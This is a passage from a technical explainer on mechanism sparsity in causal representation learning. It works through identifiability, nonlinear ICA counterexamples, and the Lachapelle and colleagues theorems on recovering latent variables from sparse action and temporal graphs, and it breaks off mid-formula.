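# Mechanism sparsity as a way to recover hidden causal variables from sequences

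## What does it mean to recover hidden causal variables from a sequence?

Mechanism sparsity is an assumption from causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to find the variables that produced raw data, such as images, and how those variables influence one another. There can be far fewer of these variables than values in the data. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) gives the example of CartPole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. One image has 720,000 pixel values, but four variables are enough to explain the motion. The image file does not list these variables, so a program has to infer them, and in general many different sets of variables explain the same images equally well.

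Mechanism sparsity is the assumption that each hidden variable depends directly on only a few earlier variables, or that each outside action directly affects only a few variables. If this is true of the real system and some further conditions hold, a model that fits the data with the fewest direct influences must recover the real variables, wholly or in part.

### A tree, a robot and a ball

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an example in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. A camera films a tree, a ball and a wheeled robot that somebody steers by remote control. The data at each time step $t$ are the image $x^t$ and the control signal $a^t$. The horizontal positions of the tree, robot and ball are latent variables, which help produce the data but are not part of them. Together they form the vector $z^t = (z_T^t, z_R^t,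 z_B^t)$.

The decoder $f$, also called the mixing function, turns the three positions at one time step into an image. Each latent variable has its own mechanism, a conditional distribution for its next value given earlier latent variables and actions. The tree's next position depends only on its earlier position. The robot's depends on its own earlier position, the control signal, and the tree's earlier position, since the robot may run into the tree. The ball's depends on its own earlier position and on those of the robot, which can knock it away, and the tree, which it can bounce off.

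Two matrices of zeros and ones record all this. The temporal graph $G^z$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ when latent variable $j$ directly influences the later values of latent variable $i$. The action graph $G^a$ does the same for actions. With the objects in the order tree, robot, ball:

$$G^z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

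Each row lists the direct causes of one object. The middle row of $G^z$ and the middle entry of $G^a$ together show that the robot's direct causes are the tree, the robot itself and the control signal. The scene has seven of the twelve possible edges, so it is only moderately sparse, but the single nonzero entry in $G^a$ is a strong restriction because it means that the remote control directly moves only the robot.

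An action in this sense can also be the label of an experiment or of the environment where the data was collected, so the literature also calls it an auxiliary variable. The word "causal" is justified mostly by the order of time, since later positions cannot affect earlier ones and an edge between past and present can therefore only point forward. Someone who recovered the positions and the graph could use them to simulate changes that nobody had filmed, such as a heavier ball or a robot with more torque.

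### What the model assumes

In symbols, the model of Lachapelle and colleagues is

$$x^t = f(z^t) + n^t, \qquad p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \prod_i p(z_i^t \mid \text{parents of } z_i),$$

where $n^t$ is Gaussian noise, independent from step to step and possibly zero, $z^{<t}$ and $a^{<t}$ stand for everything before step $t$, and the parents of $z_i$ are the earlier variables and actions with a 1 in row $i$ of the two graphs.

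The decoder $f$ must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. In our scene, this means that a single noise-free image determines all three positions. If the ball can roll out of sight behind either the tree or the robot, two different sets of positions give the same image, so $f$ has no inverse. A person watching the video could often tell from earlier frames where the ball went, but the theory does not cover that kind of inference, and Lachapelle and colleagues leave it to future work. This is a real restriction, since objects in ordinary video often pass behind one another.

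Speed is also invisible in a single frame, but it is easier to handle because it need not be a latent variable. A mechanism may depend on the whole history of positions, not just the latest one, so the ball's speed can enter through two earlier positions.

The product in the formula further assumes that the latent variables at step $t$ are independent of one another given the past. This is much weaker than assuming unconditional independence. Over a long video, the positions of robot and ball will be strongly related because the robot keeps pushing the ball around. The assumption rules out influence between variables within a single time step, as well as shared disturbances from outside the model, such as a gust of wind that moves robot and ball together. Lachapelle and colleagues defend it by arguing that causal effects take time, since nothing travels faster than light, so fast enough sampling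 puts the cause in an earlier step than the effect. The physics is sound, but an ordinary camera may be too slow, since a robot can strike a ball and send it off between one frame and the next. They acknowledge that slow sampling can create such instantaneous effects, and other methods allow for them.

The theory also requires every mechanism to spread its probability over the whole real line, whatever the past. Taken literally, this rules out a tree that never moves. In the Gaussian version that Lachapelle and colleagues offer for the scene, each position is a mean that depends on the previous step, plus random variation of fixed size, so the tree wobbles a little. The number of latent variables, here three, must be known in advance.

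### What counts as recovery

Whether anyone can recover the latent variables is a question about identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable when two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

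Their example is a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads. Enough tosses reveal that probability, so the model is identifiable. Suppose the coin is replaced by a computer program that draws a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and prints "heads" when the number is positive. The probability of heads now depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean and standard deviation of 1 give the same probability as a mean and standard deviation of 2. Because the problem is in the model, neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can distinguish the two cases.

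For the video, the parameters are the decoder, the mechanisms and the graph. The images can't determine these exactly, because they would look the same whether the ball's position were the first coordinate or the third, and whether it were measured in centimetres from the left edge or in inches from the right. The useful notion is therefore identifiability up to stated ambiguities, which means that all models that give the same distribution of observations agree on the latent variables, except for differences of a kind specified in advance.

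The entanglement map makes those differences precise. Let $f$ be the true decoder and $\hat f$ the learned one. The map

$$v = f^{-1} \circ \hat f$$

takes a set of learned coordinates, draws the image that belongs to them, and reads the true positions off that image. If each true position depends on just one learned coordinate, a different one for each object and always through an invertible function, the learned model is disentangled. Every latent variable then has a coordinate to itself, up to reordering and rescaling, and the learned graph is the true graph with its rows and columns reordered to match. (Nobody gets labels. A person still has to look at the images and notice that coordinate two is the ball.) Partial disentanglement covers the ground between this and a complete muddle. The pattern of dependence in $v$, called the entanglement graph, then has some edges missing but more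 than one per variable remaining somewhere.

Even with unlimited data, a perfect fit guarantees rather little by itself. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if two models give the same distribution of image sequences for every sequence of actions, then both decoders produce the same set of noise-free images, and $v$ is a smooth invertible function that carries one model's dynamics into the other's. The converse also holds, so we can't infer anything more from fit alone. This leaves the positions undetermined, because a smooth invertible function can mix all three of them thoroughly.

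### Why a good fit is not enough

The smallest example needs two latent variables and no time. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

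Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new pair has the same density, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent. If $z_1$ is the position of a robot and $z_2$ that of a ball, then, up to scale, $u_1$ is their average position and $u_2$ is the gap between them. A decoder that first turns $u$ back into $z$ and then applies $f$ produces the same images with the same frequencies. The same is true for any other angle, so we cannot tell from the data whether the hidden variables are robot and ball, average and gap, or any of infinitely many other pairs.

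Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, solves this problem for linear mixing when the sources are not Gaussian. Independent non-Gaussian sources lack the rotational symmetry of Gaussian ones, so the mixing matrix is identifiable up to the order and scale of the sources. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) adds that this guarantee fails with as few as two Gaussian sources.

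A camera does not mix positions linearly, though, and for nonlinear mixing the cure fails. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. One way to build false ones is the Darmois construction, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) sets out. Take two sensors whose readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each a nonlinear mixture of two hidden sources, and define

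$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Here $y_1$ is the fraction of the first sensor's readings that are at or below its current reading, $x_1$. The second variable, $y_2$, is the same fraction for the second sensor, counting only the moments when the first sensor read $x_1$. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, and $y_2$ is uniform for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $y_1$. The pair therefore passes the test of independence perfectly, but $y_1$ is just the first sensor's reading on a new scale, still a mixture of both sources. Starting from the second sensor gives a different pair that passes equally well. Requiring the variables to be non-Gaussian doesn't help either, because stretching a single coordinate can give it any distribution.

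The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) reports that later work, in 2019, extended the result from ICA to representation learning in general, showing that learning disentangled representations requires either supervision or some built-in assumption about the data or the model.

These proofs concern observations drawn independently of one another, in no particular order. A video has an order, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how temporal structure, or an observed auxiliary variable, can restore identifiability. But order does not do so automatically. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample in which the latent variables are independent given the past, just as the model requires, and still nobody can recover them. With numbers chosen here for illustration, it runs as follows. Let the next value of each of two latent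 variables be Gaussian, with equal variances and with means

$$0.5\,z_1 + 0.3\,z_2 + a \quad \text{for } z_1, \qquad 0.3\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 \quad \text{for } z_2.$$

Each variable influences both, and the action $a$ pushes only $z_1$. In the turned coordinates from above, the means become

$$0.8\,u_1 + \frac{a}{\sqrt 2} \quad \text{for } u_1, \qquad 0.2\,u_2 - \frac{a}{\sqrt 2} \quad \text{for } u_2.$$

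The noise has the same distribution after the turn, so this second model satisfies every assumption so far and fits the data exactly as well as the first. But its variables and graph are different. Each $u$ depends on its own past but not the other's, and the action now affects both.

The true model has four temporal edges and one action edge, while the turned model has two of each. Choosing the model with fewer edges in total would reject the true model, which has five edges to the turned model's four. Choosing the model with fewer action edges would reject the turned model instead. The total favors the wrong model because the true temporal graph in this example is full, so a preference for sparse temporal graphs counts against it. Sparsity is a useful criterion for choosing models only where the true graph is sparse.

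### Sparse in which sense?

Mechanism sparsity is the assumption that the true graphs $G^z$ or $G^a$, or both, contain few ones. The corresponding learning rule is to choose, among the models that fit the data, one whose learned graph has as few ones as possible. The robot scene suggests why this might work. The remote control moves only the robot. A model whose coordinates are the average position of the robot and ball and the gap between them needs two action edges instead of one, because a push on the robot changes both coordinates. Mixing variables tends to add edges in this way, though the proof requires a more careful argument.

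The word "sparsity" also describes a different assumption, used in sparse coding, that most entries of the latent vector are zero at any moment. Volodin illustrates the difference with a player on a five-by-five grid. If each cell has its own variable, equal to 1 when the player is there and 0 otherwise, only one of the 25 variables is active at a time. But whether a cell holds the player next depends on the neighbouring cells and the chosen move, and the code doesn't reflect that the player has just two coordinates. If the variables are instead the player's row and column, numbered from 1, neither is ever zero, so the activations aren't sparse. Yet the graph has only six edges, because each coordinate depends on its own previous value and each of the four moves affects one coordinate. Volodin concludes that sparse features are neither necessary nor sufficient for simple explanations of the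 dynamics.

Sparsity can also be assumed in the decoder, so that each latent variable affects only a few pixels. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, a 2022 paper cited in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025), has this idea in its title. A lamp added to the scene with the robot would violate this assumption, because its brightness changes every pixel. Mechanism sparsity allows each variable to affect the whole image, so the lamp is not a problem as long as its brightness has few causes and all the variables can still be told apart in the image.

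However, Volodin shows how counting edges goes wrong when the map between observations and variables is unrestricted. If the cells of the grid are numbered from 1 to 25, a single variable describes the player's whole state. The graph is then about as small as possible, but the mechanism is an opaque rule about cell numbers. The same trick works for continuous quantities, because there are one-to-one maps from a square to a line segment, although they are extremely jagged. The assumptions of Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out, because the theory fixes the number of latent variables from the start and no smooth map with a smooth inverse can turn three dimensions into one.

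### Where the idea came from

The belief that high-level concepts are sparsely connected predates any theorem about it. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017, revised 2019), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that the concepts people handle in language follow a sparse factor graph. A factor graph breaks a joint distribution into pieces that each constrain a subset of the variables, and it is sparse when those subsets are small. The model for this is a sentence, which involves only a few things and can still be very likely true. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) repeats the assumption and connects it to what natural language can conveniently describe.

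A related approach, in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), starts from the observation that an agent can usually alter only one or a few high-level variables at a time. It uses the resulting small shifts in the data as a training signal for finding those variables. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis, the sparse mechanism shift, which says that when a distribution changes a little, usually only some of its causal mechanisms have changed. If the action is the label of the environment, the hypothesis means that $G^a$ is sparse, with each label affecting few latent variables.

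Two projects turned these ideas into methods in 2021. Volodin's master's thesis at EPFL trains a network to find variables in pixels and, at the same time, the sparsest causal graph that predicts them. In one toy environment, the method found a correct graph simpler than the one Volodin had expected. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, credit the thesis as independent and very similar work, but note that it doesn't formally analyze identifiability. They contributed that theory, and believe they were the first to show formally that sparse dependencies can be enough to recover latent variables.

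That theory developed over three papers. A workshop paper at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Discovering Latent Causal Variables via Mechanism Sparsity*, introduced the principle and tested it in toy experiments. The longer conference version of 2022 proved full disentanglement, but only for mechanisms from the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and for true graphs that meet a particular criterion. The journal version of 2026 drops both restrictions, allowing mechanisms of almost any smooth form and any graph without instantaneous effects. Its guarantee is weaker, because for some graphs certain variables stay mixed. Given the true graph, the theorems can be used to determine which ones.

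## Why does a sparse graph force the learned variables to separate?

In the remote control scene, a model that mixes the robot's position with the ball's needs an extra action edge. Lachapelle and colleagues turn this observation into a proof. They compare the true model with a learned one that fits equally well, and work out which edges the learned graph must contain for each way of mixing the variables.

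### What a perfect fit implies

The proof starts from the entanglement map $v = f^{-1} \circ \hat f$, which converts learned coordinates into true ones. If both models give the same distribution of images for every sequence of actions, then

$$\hat p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = p\big(v(z^t) \mid v(z^{<t}), a^{<t}\big)\, \lvert \det Dv(z^t) \rvert .$$

A hat marks quantities in the learned model. To find the learned density of the next coordinates, we use $v$ to convert them and their whole past into the true variables, then evaluate the true density there. The matrix $Dv(z^t)$ is the Jacobian of $v$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which true variable $i$ changes when learned coordinate $j$ changes. Its determinant corrects for how $v$ stretches space, so that the total probability remains 1.

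To derive this equation from the images, we first have to account for any noise in them. The distribution of noisy images is the distribution of clean images blurred by the Gaussian noise. A Fourier transform turns blurring into multiplication by a function that is never zero, so we can divide the noise out, provided both models use the same noise variance. The two models' distributions of clean images must then also be equal. A change of variables relates the densities of the two latent sequences up to step $t$, and dividing by the same relation up to step $t-1$ gives the equation above.

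Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) proved a very similar result in *Properties from Mechanisms*, which shows which transformations remain to be ruled out. If the true mechanism were known exactly, $v$ could only be a transformation that commutes with it, meaning that transforming the variables and then taking a time step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming them. For example, the laws of motion commute with a change of units. A mechanism that leaves every variable unchanged commutes with every invertible transformation, so knowing it does not help identify the coordinates.

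Knowing only a family of possible mechanisms adds a further ambiguity, because one mechanism in the family may match another after a change of coordinates, just as multiplying numbers becomes addition after taking logarithms. Ahuja and colleagues prove that there are no other sources of ambiguity once a model reconstructs the data perfectly. Limiting the number of edges removes mechanisms from the family, but it separates the variables only if it removes every mechanism that can match the true one by mixing them.

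### Differentiating twice

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \hat p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \log p\big(v(z^t) \mid v(z^{<t}), a^{<t}\big) + \log \lvert \det Dv(z^t) \rvert .$$

The last term is awkward, but it depends only on the current coordinates. Differentiate both sides by $z^t$, and then by the action $a^\tau$ at some earlier step $\tau$. The awkward term contains no action, so it vanishes, and the chain rule leaves

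$$\hat H = Dv(z^t)^\top H .$$

Here $H$ is a block of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the true log density. It has one row for each latent variable and one column for each action:

$$H_{i\ell} = \frac{\partial^2 \log p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t})}{\partial a_\ell^\tau \, \partial z_i^t} .$$

The entry measures how much action $\ell$ changes the slope of the log density along variable $i$. For a Gaussian variable of fixed variance it has a simpler meaning: it is the shift in the variable's mean per unit of action, divided by the variance. The matrix $\hat H$ is the same thing for the learned model, and the symbol $\top$ means that rows and columns trade places. Written out for one learned coordinate $j$, the equation is

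$$\hat H_{j\ell} = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_j}\, H_{i\ell} .$$

So an action's apparent effect on a learned coordinate is the sum of the action's real effects on all the variables that change with that coordinate.

Both matrices inherit zeros from their graphs. Since the latent variables at step $t$ are independent given the past, the log density is a sum with one term per variable:

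$$\log p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \sum_j \log p(z_j^t \mid \text{parents of } z_j) .$$

The current value $z_i^t$ appears only in its own term, so differentiating with respect to $z_i^t$ removes all the others. If action $\ell$ is not a parent of variable $i$, the remaining term doesn't contain that action, so the second derivative is zero. So $H$ can be nonzero only where $G^a$ has an edge, and by the same argument $\hat H$ can be nonzero only where $\hat G^a$ has one.

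This part of the proof requires that there are no instantaneous effects. If a control $a$ pushes only the ball, but the robot's position at step $t$ also shifts the ball within the same step, then with noise variance 1 the ball's term might be $-\tfrac12 (z_B^t - z_R^t - a)^2$, up to a constant. Differentiating it by $z_R^t$ and then by $a$ gives $-1$. The Hessian therefore has a nonzero entry for the robot even though the graph has no edge from the control to the robot, so the Hessian's zeros no longer match the graph's.

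### Two robots and a rotation

Take two robots, each with its own remote control. At every step each robot stays where it was, apart from the push and some Gaussian noise of variance 1. A unit push on the first control moves the first robot by 1, and a unit push on the second control moves the second robot by 2. The means of the next positions are therefore

$$z_1 + a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad z_2 + 2a_2 ,$$

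and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Now let a learned model use the turned coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the earlier examples, here the robots' average position and the gap between them. The model again fits the images exactly as well as the true one. The entanglement map and its effect on the Hessian are

$$v(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} u, \qquad \hat H = Dv^\top H = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

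Each control changes both the average and the gap, so all four entries are nonzero and the learned model needs four action edges, while the true model needs two. The temporal graph doesn't distinguish the models, because each coordinate depends only on its own past in both.

For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the learned Hessian is

$$\hat H = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & 2\sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & 2\cos\theta \end{pmatrix} .$$

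An entry is zero only if the sine or the cosine is zero, which happens at multiples of 90 degrees. At 0 degrees, the learned coordinates are the true ones. At 90 degrees, they are the second robot's position and the first robot's position with its sign reversed. The coordinates at 180 and 270 degrees differ from these only in sign. In all four cases, each robot has its own coordinate. Any other angle, even one degree, requires four edges.

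The equation also covers maps that curve as well as rotate. Because $H$ is diagonal, with no zeros on the diagonal, $\hat H$ has exactly as many nonzero entries as the Jacobian $Dv(z)$ at every point. A learned action graph with two edges therefore allows only two nonzero entries in the Jacobian. An invertible two-by-two matrix with two nonzero entries has one in each row and each column, so each robot's position depends on a single learned coordinate, through a function that may be nonlinear.

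### When effects cancel

In general a sparse $\hat H$ need not mean a sparse Jacobian, because the sum in the formula for $\hat H_{j\ell}$ can cancel. Replace the two controls with a single one that pushes both robots by 1. The Hessian is now one column, and the 45-degree rotation gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat H = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Pushing both robots equally changes their average position but not the gap between them. A rotated model that uses the average and the gap as its variables therefore has one action edge, while the true model has two, so choosing the sparser graph gives the wrong variables.

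Now suppose the push sometimes moves the robots by 1 and 1, and sometimes by 1 and 2, depending on what happened earlier. The rotation still cancels the effect on the gap in the first case, but in the second the gap changes by $1/\sqrt2$. No other coordinate can be unaffected in both cases, because a small change in such a coordinate would have to move the robots by amounts $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$, which is possible only if both are zero. So every model that fits exactly needs at least two edges.

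Lachapelle and colleagues make this a general condition, sufficient influence. Let $\mathrm{Ch}_\ell$ be the set of latent variables that action $\ell$ directly affects, and let $k$ be their number. For almost every value $z$ of the current variables, and for every action $\ell$, there must be $k$ histories $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_k$ such that

$$\operatorname{span}\{H_{\cdot\ell}(z, \gamma_1), \dots, H_{\cdot\ell}(z, \gamma_k)\} = \mathbb{R}^{d_z}_{\mathrm{Ch}_\ell} .$$

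A history is a choice of time steps, earlier latent variables and earlier actions, and $H_{\cdot\ell}$ is the column of $H$ for action $\ell$. The span of a set of vectors is every vector we can build by scaling and adding them. The right-hand side is the set of all vectors with $d_z$ entries, one for each latent variable, that are zero outside $\mathrm{Ch}_\ell$. The effects of each action must therefore point in enough different directions to span the space of its targets. An action with one target needs only one history in which it has a nonzero effect, so the two separate controls meet the condition. An action with two targets needs two histories whose effect vectors are not multiples of each other.

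The condition requires the influences in the real system to be sufficiently varied, so better training can't make it hold. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) compares the role of such conditions to that of faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. Both rule out coincidences that would hide an influence.

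### The theorem for actions

The main result for continuous actions, Theorem 1 of Lachapelle and colleagues, concerns a true model and a learned model that both have an invertible smooth decoder, latent variables independent given the past, and mechanisms that follow their graphs. The densities must also have continuous second derivatives. Suppose that

1. the two models give the same distribution of observations for every sequence of actions, and
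2. the actions have sufficient influence in the true model.

Then the learned action graph contains a copy of the true one, with the latent variables possibly in a different order. In symbols, $PG^a \subseteq \hat G^a$ for some permutation matrix $P$. Suppose further that

3. the learned action graph has no more edges than the true one.

Then $\hat G^a = PG^a$, and the entanglement map has the form $v = c \circ P^\top$. The map $P^\top$ reorders the learned coordinates to match the true variables. The map $c$ is smooth and invertible, and its output for variable $i$ may depend on coordinate $k \neq i$ only if every action that affects variable $i$ also affects variable $k$.

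With two robots and two controls, each robot has a control that doesn't affect the other, so $c$ can't mix them. In other systems, the rule permits some mixing, depending on the graph. The theorem doesn't restrict the temporal graph and applies even to data with no time dependence. For discrete actions, such as the labels of experiments, a companion theorem uses a difference taken between two values of the action instead of the derivative with respect to the action. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

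### How the proof works

The equation $\hat H = Dv^\top H$ holds for every history, and $Dv$ depends only on the current coordinates, so it stays the same across histories when those coordinates are fixed. $Dv^\top$ therefore maps any linear combination of the columns of $H$ for action $\ell$, taken from different histories, to a vector that is nonzero only where the learned graph has an edge from $\ell$.

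Sufficient influence means that these combinations include the vector with a 1 for target $i$ and zeros elsewhere, as if the action had affected that variable alone. The matrix $Dv^\top$ carries this vector to row $i$ of the Jacobian, whose nonzero entries mark the learned coordinates that true variable $i$ depends on. This gives the central fact of the proof:

*If action $\ell$ affects true variable $i$, and variable $i$ depends on learned coordinate $j$, then the learned graph has an edge from $\ell$ to $j$.*

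Cancellation can no longer make an edge disappear from the graph. In the 45-degree model, each robot's position depends on both learned coordinates, so each of the two controls needs two edges, for a total of four.

The next step is to match each true variable with a learned coordinate. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column. For a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad - bc$. The Jacobian is invertible, so its determinant isn't zero, and at least one of the products must be nonzero. That product pairs every true variable $i$ with a different learned coordinate $s(i)$ that the variable depends on. If the Jacobian has no zeros, many pairings work, but the proof uses only one.

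By the central fact, every true edge from an action to variable $i$ gives a learned edge from the same action to $s(i)$. Different true edges give different learned edges, so the learned graph contains a copy of the true graph. This part of the proof doesn't use sparsity. Under sufficient influence, any model that fits perfectly therefore has at least as many action edges as the true graph.

Condition 3 then ensures that every learned edge is a copy of a true one. Suppose variable $i$ depends on $s(k)$, the coordinate paired with another variable $k$. Then every action that affects $i$ has a learned edge to $s(k)$, and because that edge is a copy of a true one, the action also affects $k$. So if some action affects $i$ but not $k$, $i$ can't depend on $s(k)$, which is the rule for $c$ in the theorem.

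The argument so far does not rule out that the first learned coordinate represents the first robot in one part of the space and the second robot in another. For two robots with separate controls, the Jacobian would then have to change from a matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal to one with nonzero entries only off it. Because the Jacobian varies continuously, it would have to pass through a matrix of both kinds. Only the zero matrix is of both kinds, and it is not invertible, so the pairing of coordinates with robots cannot change. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that the pairing is fixed for every graph, and use continuity again to cover the exceptional points where sufficient influence may fail.

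### When the sparsity is in time

If there are no useful actions, the temporal graph can take their place. Differentiate the logarithms by $z^t$ as before, but then by the latent variables at an earlier step, $z^\tau$, instead of by an action. The earlier variables pass through the entanglement map too, so the chain rule adds a second Jacobian:

$$\hat H = Dv(z^t)^\top \, H \, Dv(z^\tau) .$$

Here $H$ is a square matrix with a row for each current variable and a column for each earlier one, and an entry can be nonzero only where $G^z$ has an edge.

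Two robots again show what the extra factor does. Suppose each robot's next position depends on its own past only, with strengths $h_1$ and $h_2$. A 45-degree rotation gives

$$\hat H = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} h_1 + h_2 & h_2 - h_1 \\ h_2 - h_1 & h_1 + h_2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the strengths are always equal, as in the example with the remote controls, the rotated model needs two temporal edges, the same number as the true model. Once the strengths differ in some situation, the rotated model needs all four.

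Theorem 3 of Lachapelle and colleagues is the general result. Its proof would be difficult with two different Jacobians, so it considers only histories in which the earlier value $z^\tau$ equals the current value $z^t$, which makes both Jacobians the same matrix. Sufficient influence now means that, for almost every $z$, there are as many such histories as $G^z$ has edges, and their Hessians span the space of all matrices with zeros wherever $G^z$ has zeros. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-robot example, fixed strengths of 1 and 2 already rule out the 45-degree rotation, although all the Hessians are the same and span only one of the required two dimensions.

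The proof's central fact now involves two variables. If variable $j$ influences variable $i$, every learned coordinate that $j$ depends on must have an edge to every learned coordinate that $i$ depends on. If each variable depends on two coordinates, one true edge becomes four learned edges. As before, the pairing argument implies that the learned temporal graph contains a copy of the true graph. If the learned graph has no more edges than the true graph, the two are identical up to the order of the variables. Variable $i$ can then depend on the coordinate paired with variable $k$ only if every direct cause of $i$ is also a direct cause of $k$, and $k$ directly influences everything that $i$ directly influences.

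The theorem also explains more fully why sparsity failed in the earlier example with a full temporal graph, where the turned model needed only two temporal edges instead of four. The effects in that example never vary, so the Hessian is the same for every history and spans only one dimension, whereas sufficient influence requires four dimensions for four edges. Sufficient influence would have prevented the turned model from having fewer edges, but it would not have separated the variables. In a full graph, all variables have the same causes and effects, so the rule permits any mixing.

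Requiring the earlier value to equal the current one limits where Theorem 3 applies. If the system has no actions and its next state depends only on the latest one, fixing the latest state leaves nothing to vary. There is then only one Hessian, and the condition fails whenever the graph has more than one edge. Without actions, Theorem 3 can therefore apply only if the next state also depends on states before the latest one.

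In the 2022 conference version, Lachapelle and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting themselves to the exponential family. For Gaussian variables with fixed variance and means that vary enough, the entanglement map is linear, so a constant matrix $L$ replaces the Jacobian. Since $L$ is the same everywhere, the proof can combine histories with different earlier values, and one step of memory can be enough. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien extend this linear version to arbitrary graphs. They show that $L$ is the product of a permutation matrix and a matrix whose guaranteed zeros the true graph determines.

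If a system meets the conditions for both actions and time, the two sets of restrictions apply together. This needs a short separate proof, because the two theorems might have ordered the learned coordinates differently.

### What counts as a perfect fit

Every step above relies on two distributions being exactly equal, which no finite dataset can establish. Lachapelle and colleagues note that fitting by maximum likelihood would achieve this equality with unlimited data, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the real system and training finds the best solution. Their own training method also needs a sufficiently accurate way of inferring the latent variables from the images.

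The theorems give no bound on how mixed the variables can be when the fit is only close, but we can work it out for the example with two controls. A rotation by one degree adds two false effects, of about 0.017 and 0.035 per unit push. If the pushes have variance 1 and the images contain no noise, the standard error of an estimated effect after $n$ steps is about $1/\sqrt n$, so it shrinks to the size of the smaller effect after about 3,300 steps. A rotation by ten degrees adds effects ten times as large, for which about 33 steps are enough. In this system, a model that fits almost perfectly with two action edges has almost the right variables. The system is simple and linear, though, and the proof does not guarantee the same for a decoder that turns positions into video.

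The limit on edges is also hard to set, because nobody training a model knows how many edges the true graph has. In theory, the right limit is the smallest number of edges that still allows a perfect fit, since the true model fits perfectly and, under sufficient influence, no perfect fit has fewer edges. In practice, a person has to choose how strongly to favor sparse graphs, and can favor them too much or too little. With two robots and two controls, a limit of one action edge makes a perfect fit impossible, while a limit of four admits every rotation.

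## Which patterns of influence separate every variable, and which leave some mixed?

A model can fit the data perfectly, with the same number of edges as the true graph, and still leave some variables mixed. The theorems' guarantees about this mixing depend only on the true graph, so anyone who has the graph can work them out before training a model.

### Reading the result off the graph

Let learned coordinate $j$ be the one paired with true variable $j$. Let $C$ be the entanglement graph, with $C_{ij} = 1$ if true variable $i$ depends on learned coordinate $j$ and $C_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Complete disentanglement means that $C$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

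By the theorem for actions, variable $i$ can depend on coordinate $j$ only if every action that affects $i$ also affects $j$. In symbols,

$$G^a_{i\cdot} \not\subseteq G^a_{j\cdot} \implies C_{ij} = 0,$$

where $G^a_{i\cdot}$ is row $i$ of the action graph, read as the set of actions that affect variable $i$.

Lachapelle and colleagues call maps that obey this rule graph-preserving, after an equivalent definition. A map preserves the graph if, for every matrix $M$ that is zero wherever $G^a$ is zero, $C^\top M$ is zero in those places too. The Hessian in the proof is one such $M$. To see why this definition implies the rule, suppose action $\ell$ affects $i$ but not $j$, and let $M$ have a 1 in row $i$ and column $\ell$ and zeros elsewhere. The entry of $C^\top M$ in row $j$ and column $\ell$ is then $C_{ij}$. Since $G^a$ is zero in that position, $C_{ij}$ must be zero.

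Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien give a formula that checks all pairs at once. If $S$ is the graph and $\mathbf 1$ stands for a matrix of ones, $C$ can be nonzero only where

$$\big[\mathbf 1 - S(\mathbf 1 - S)^\top\big]_+$$

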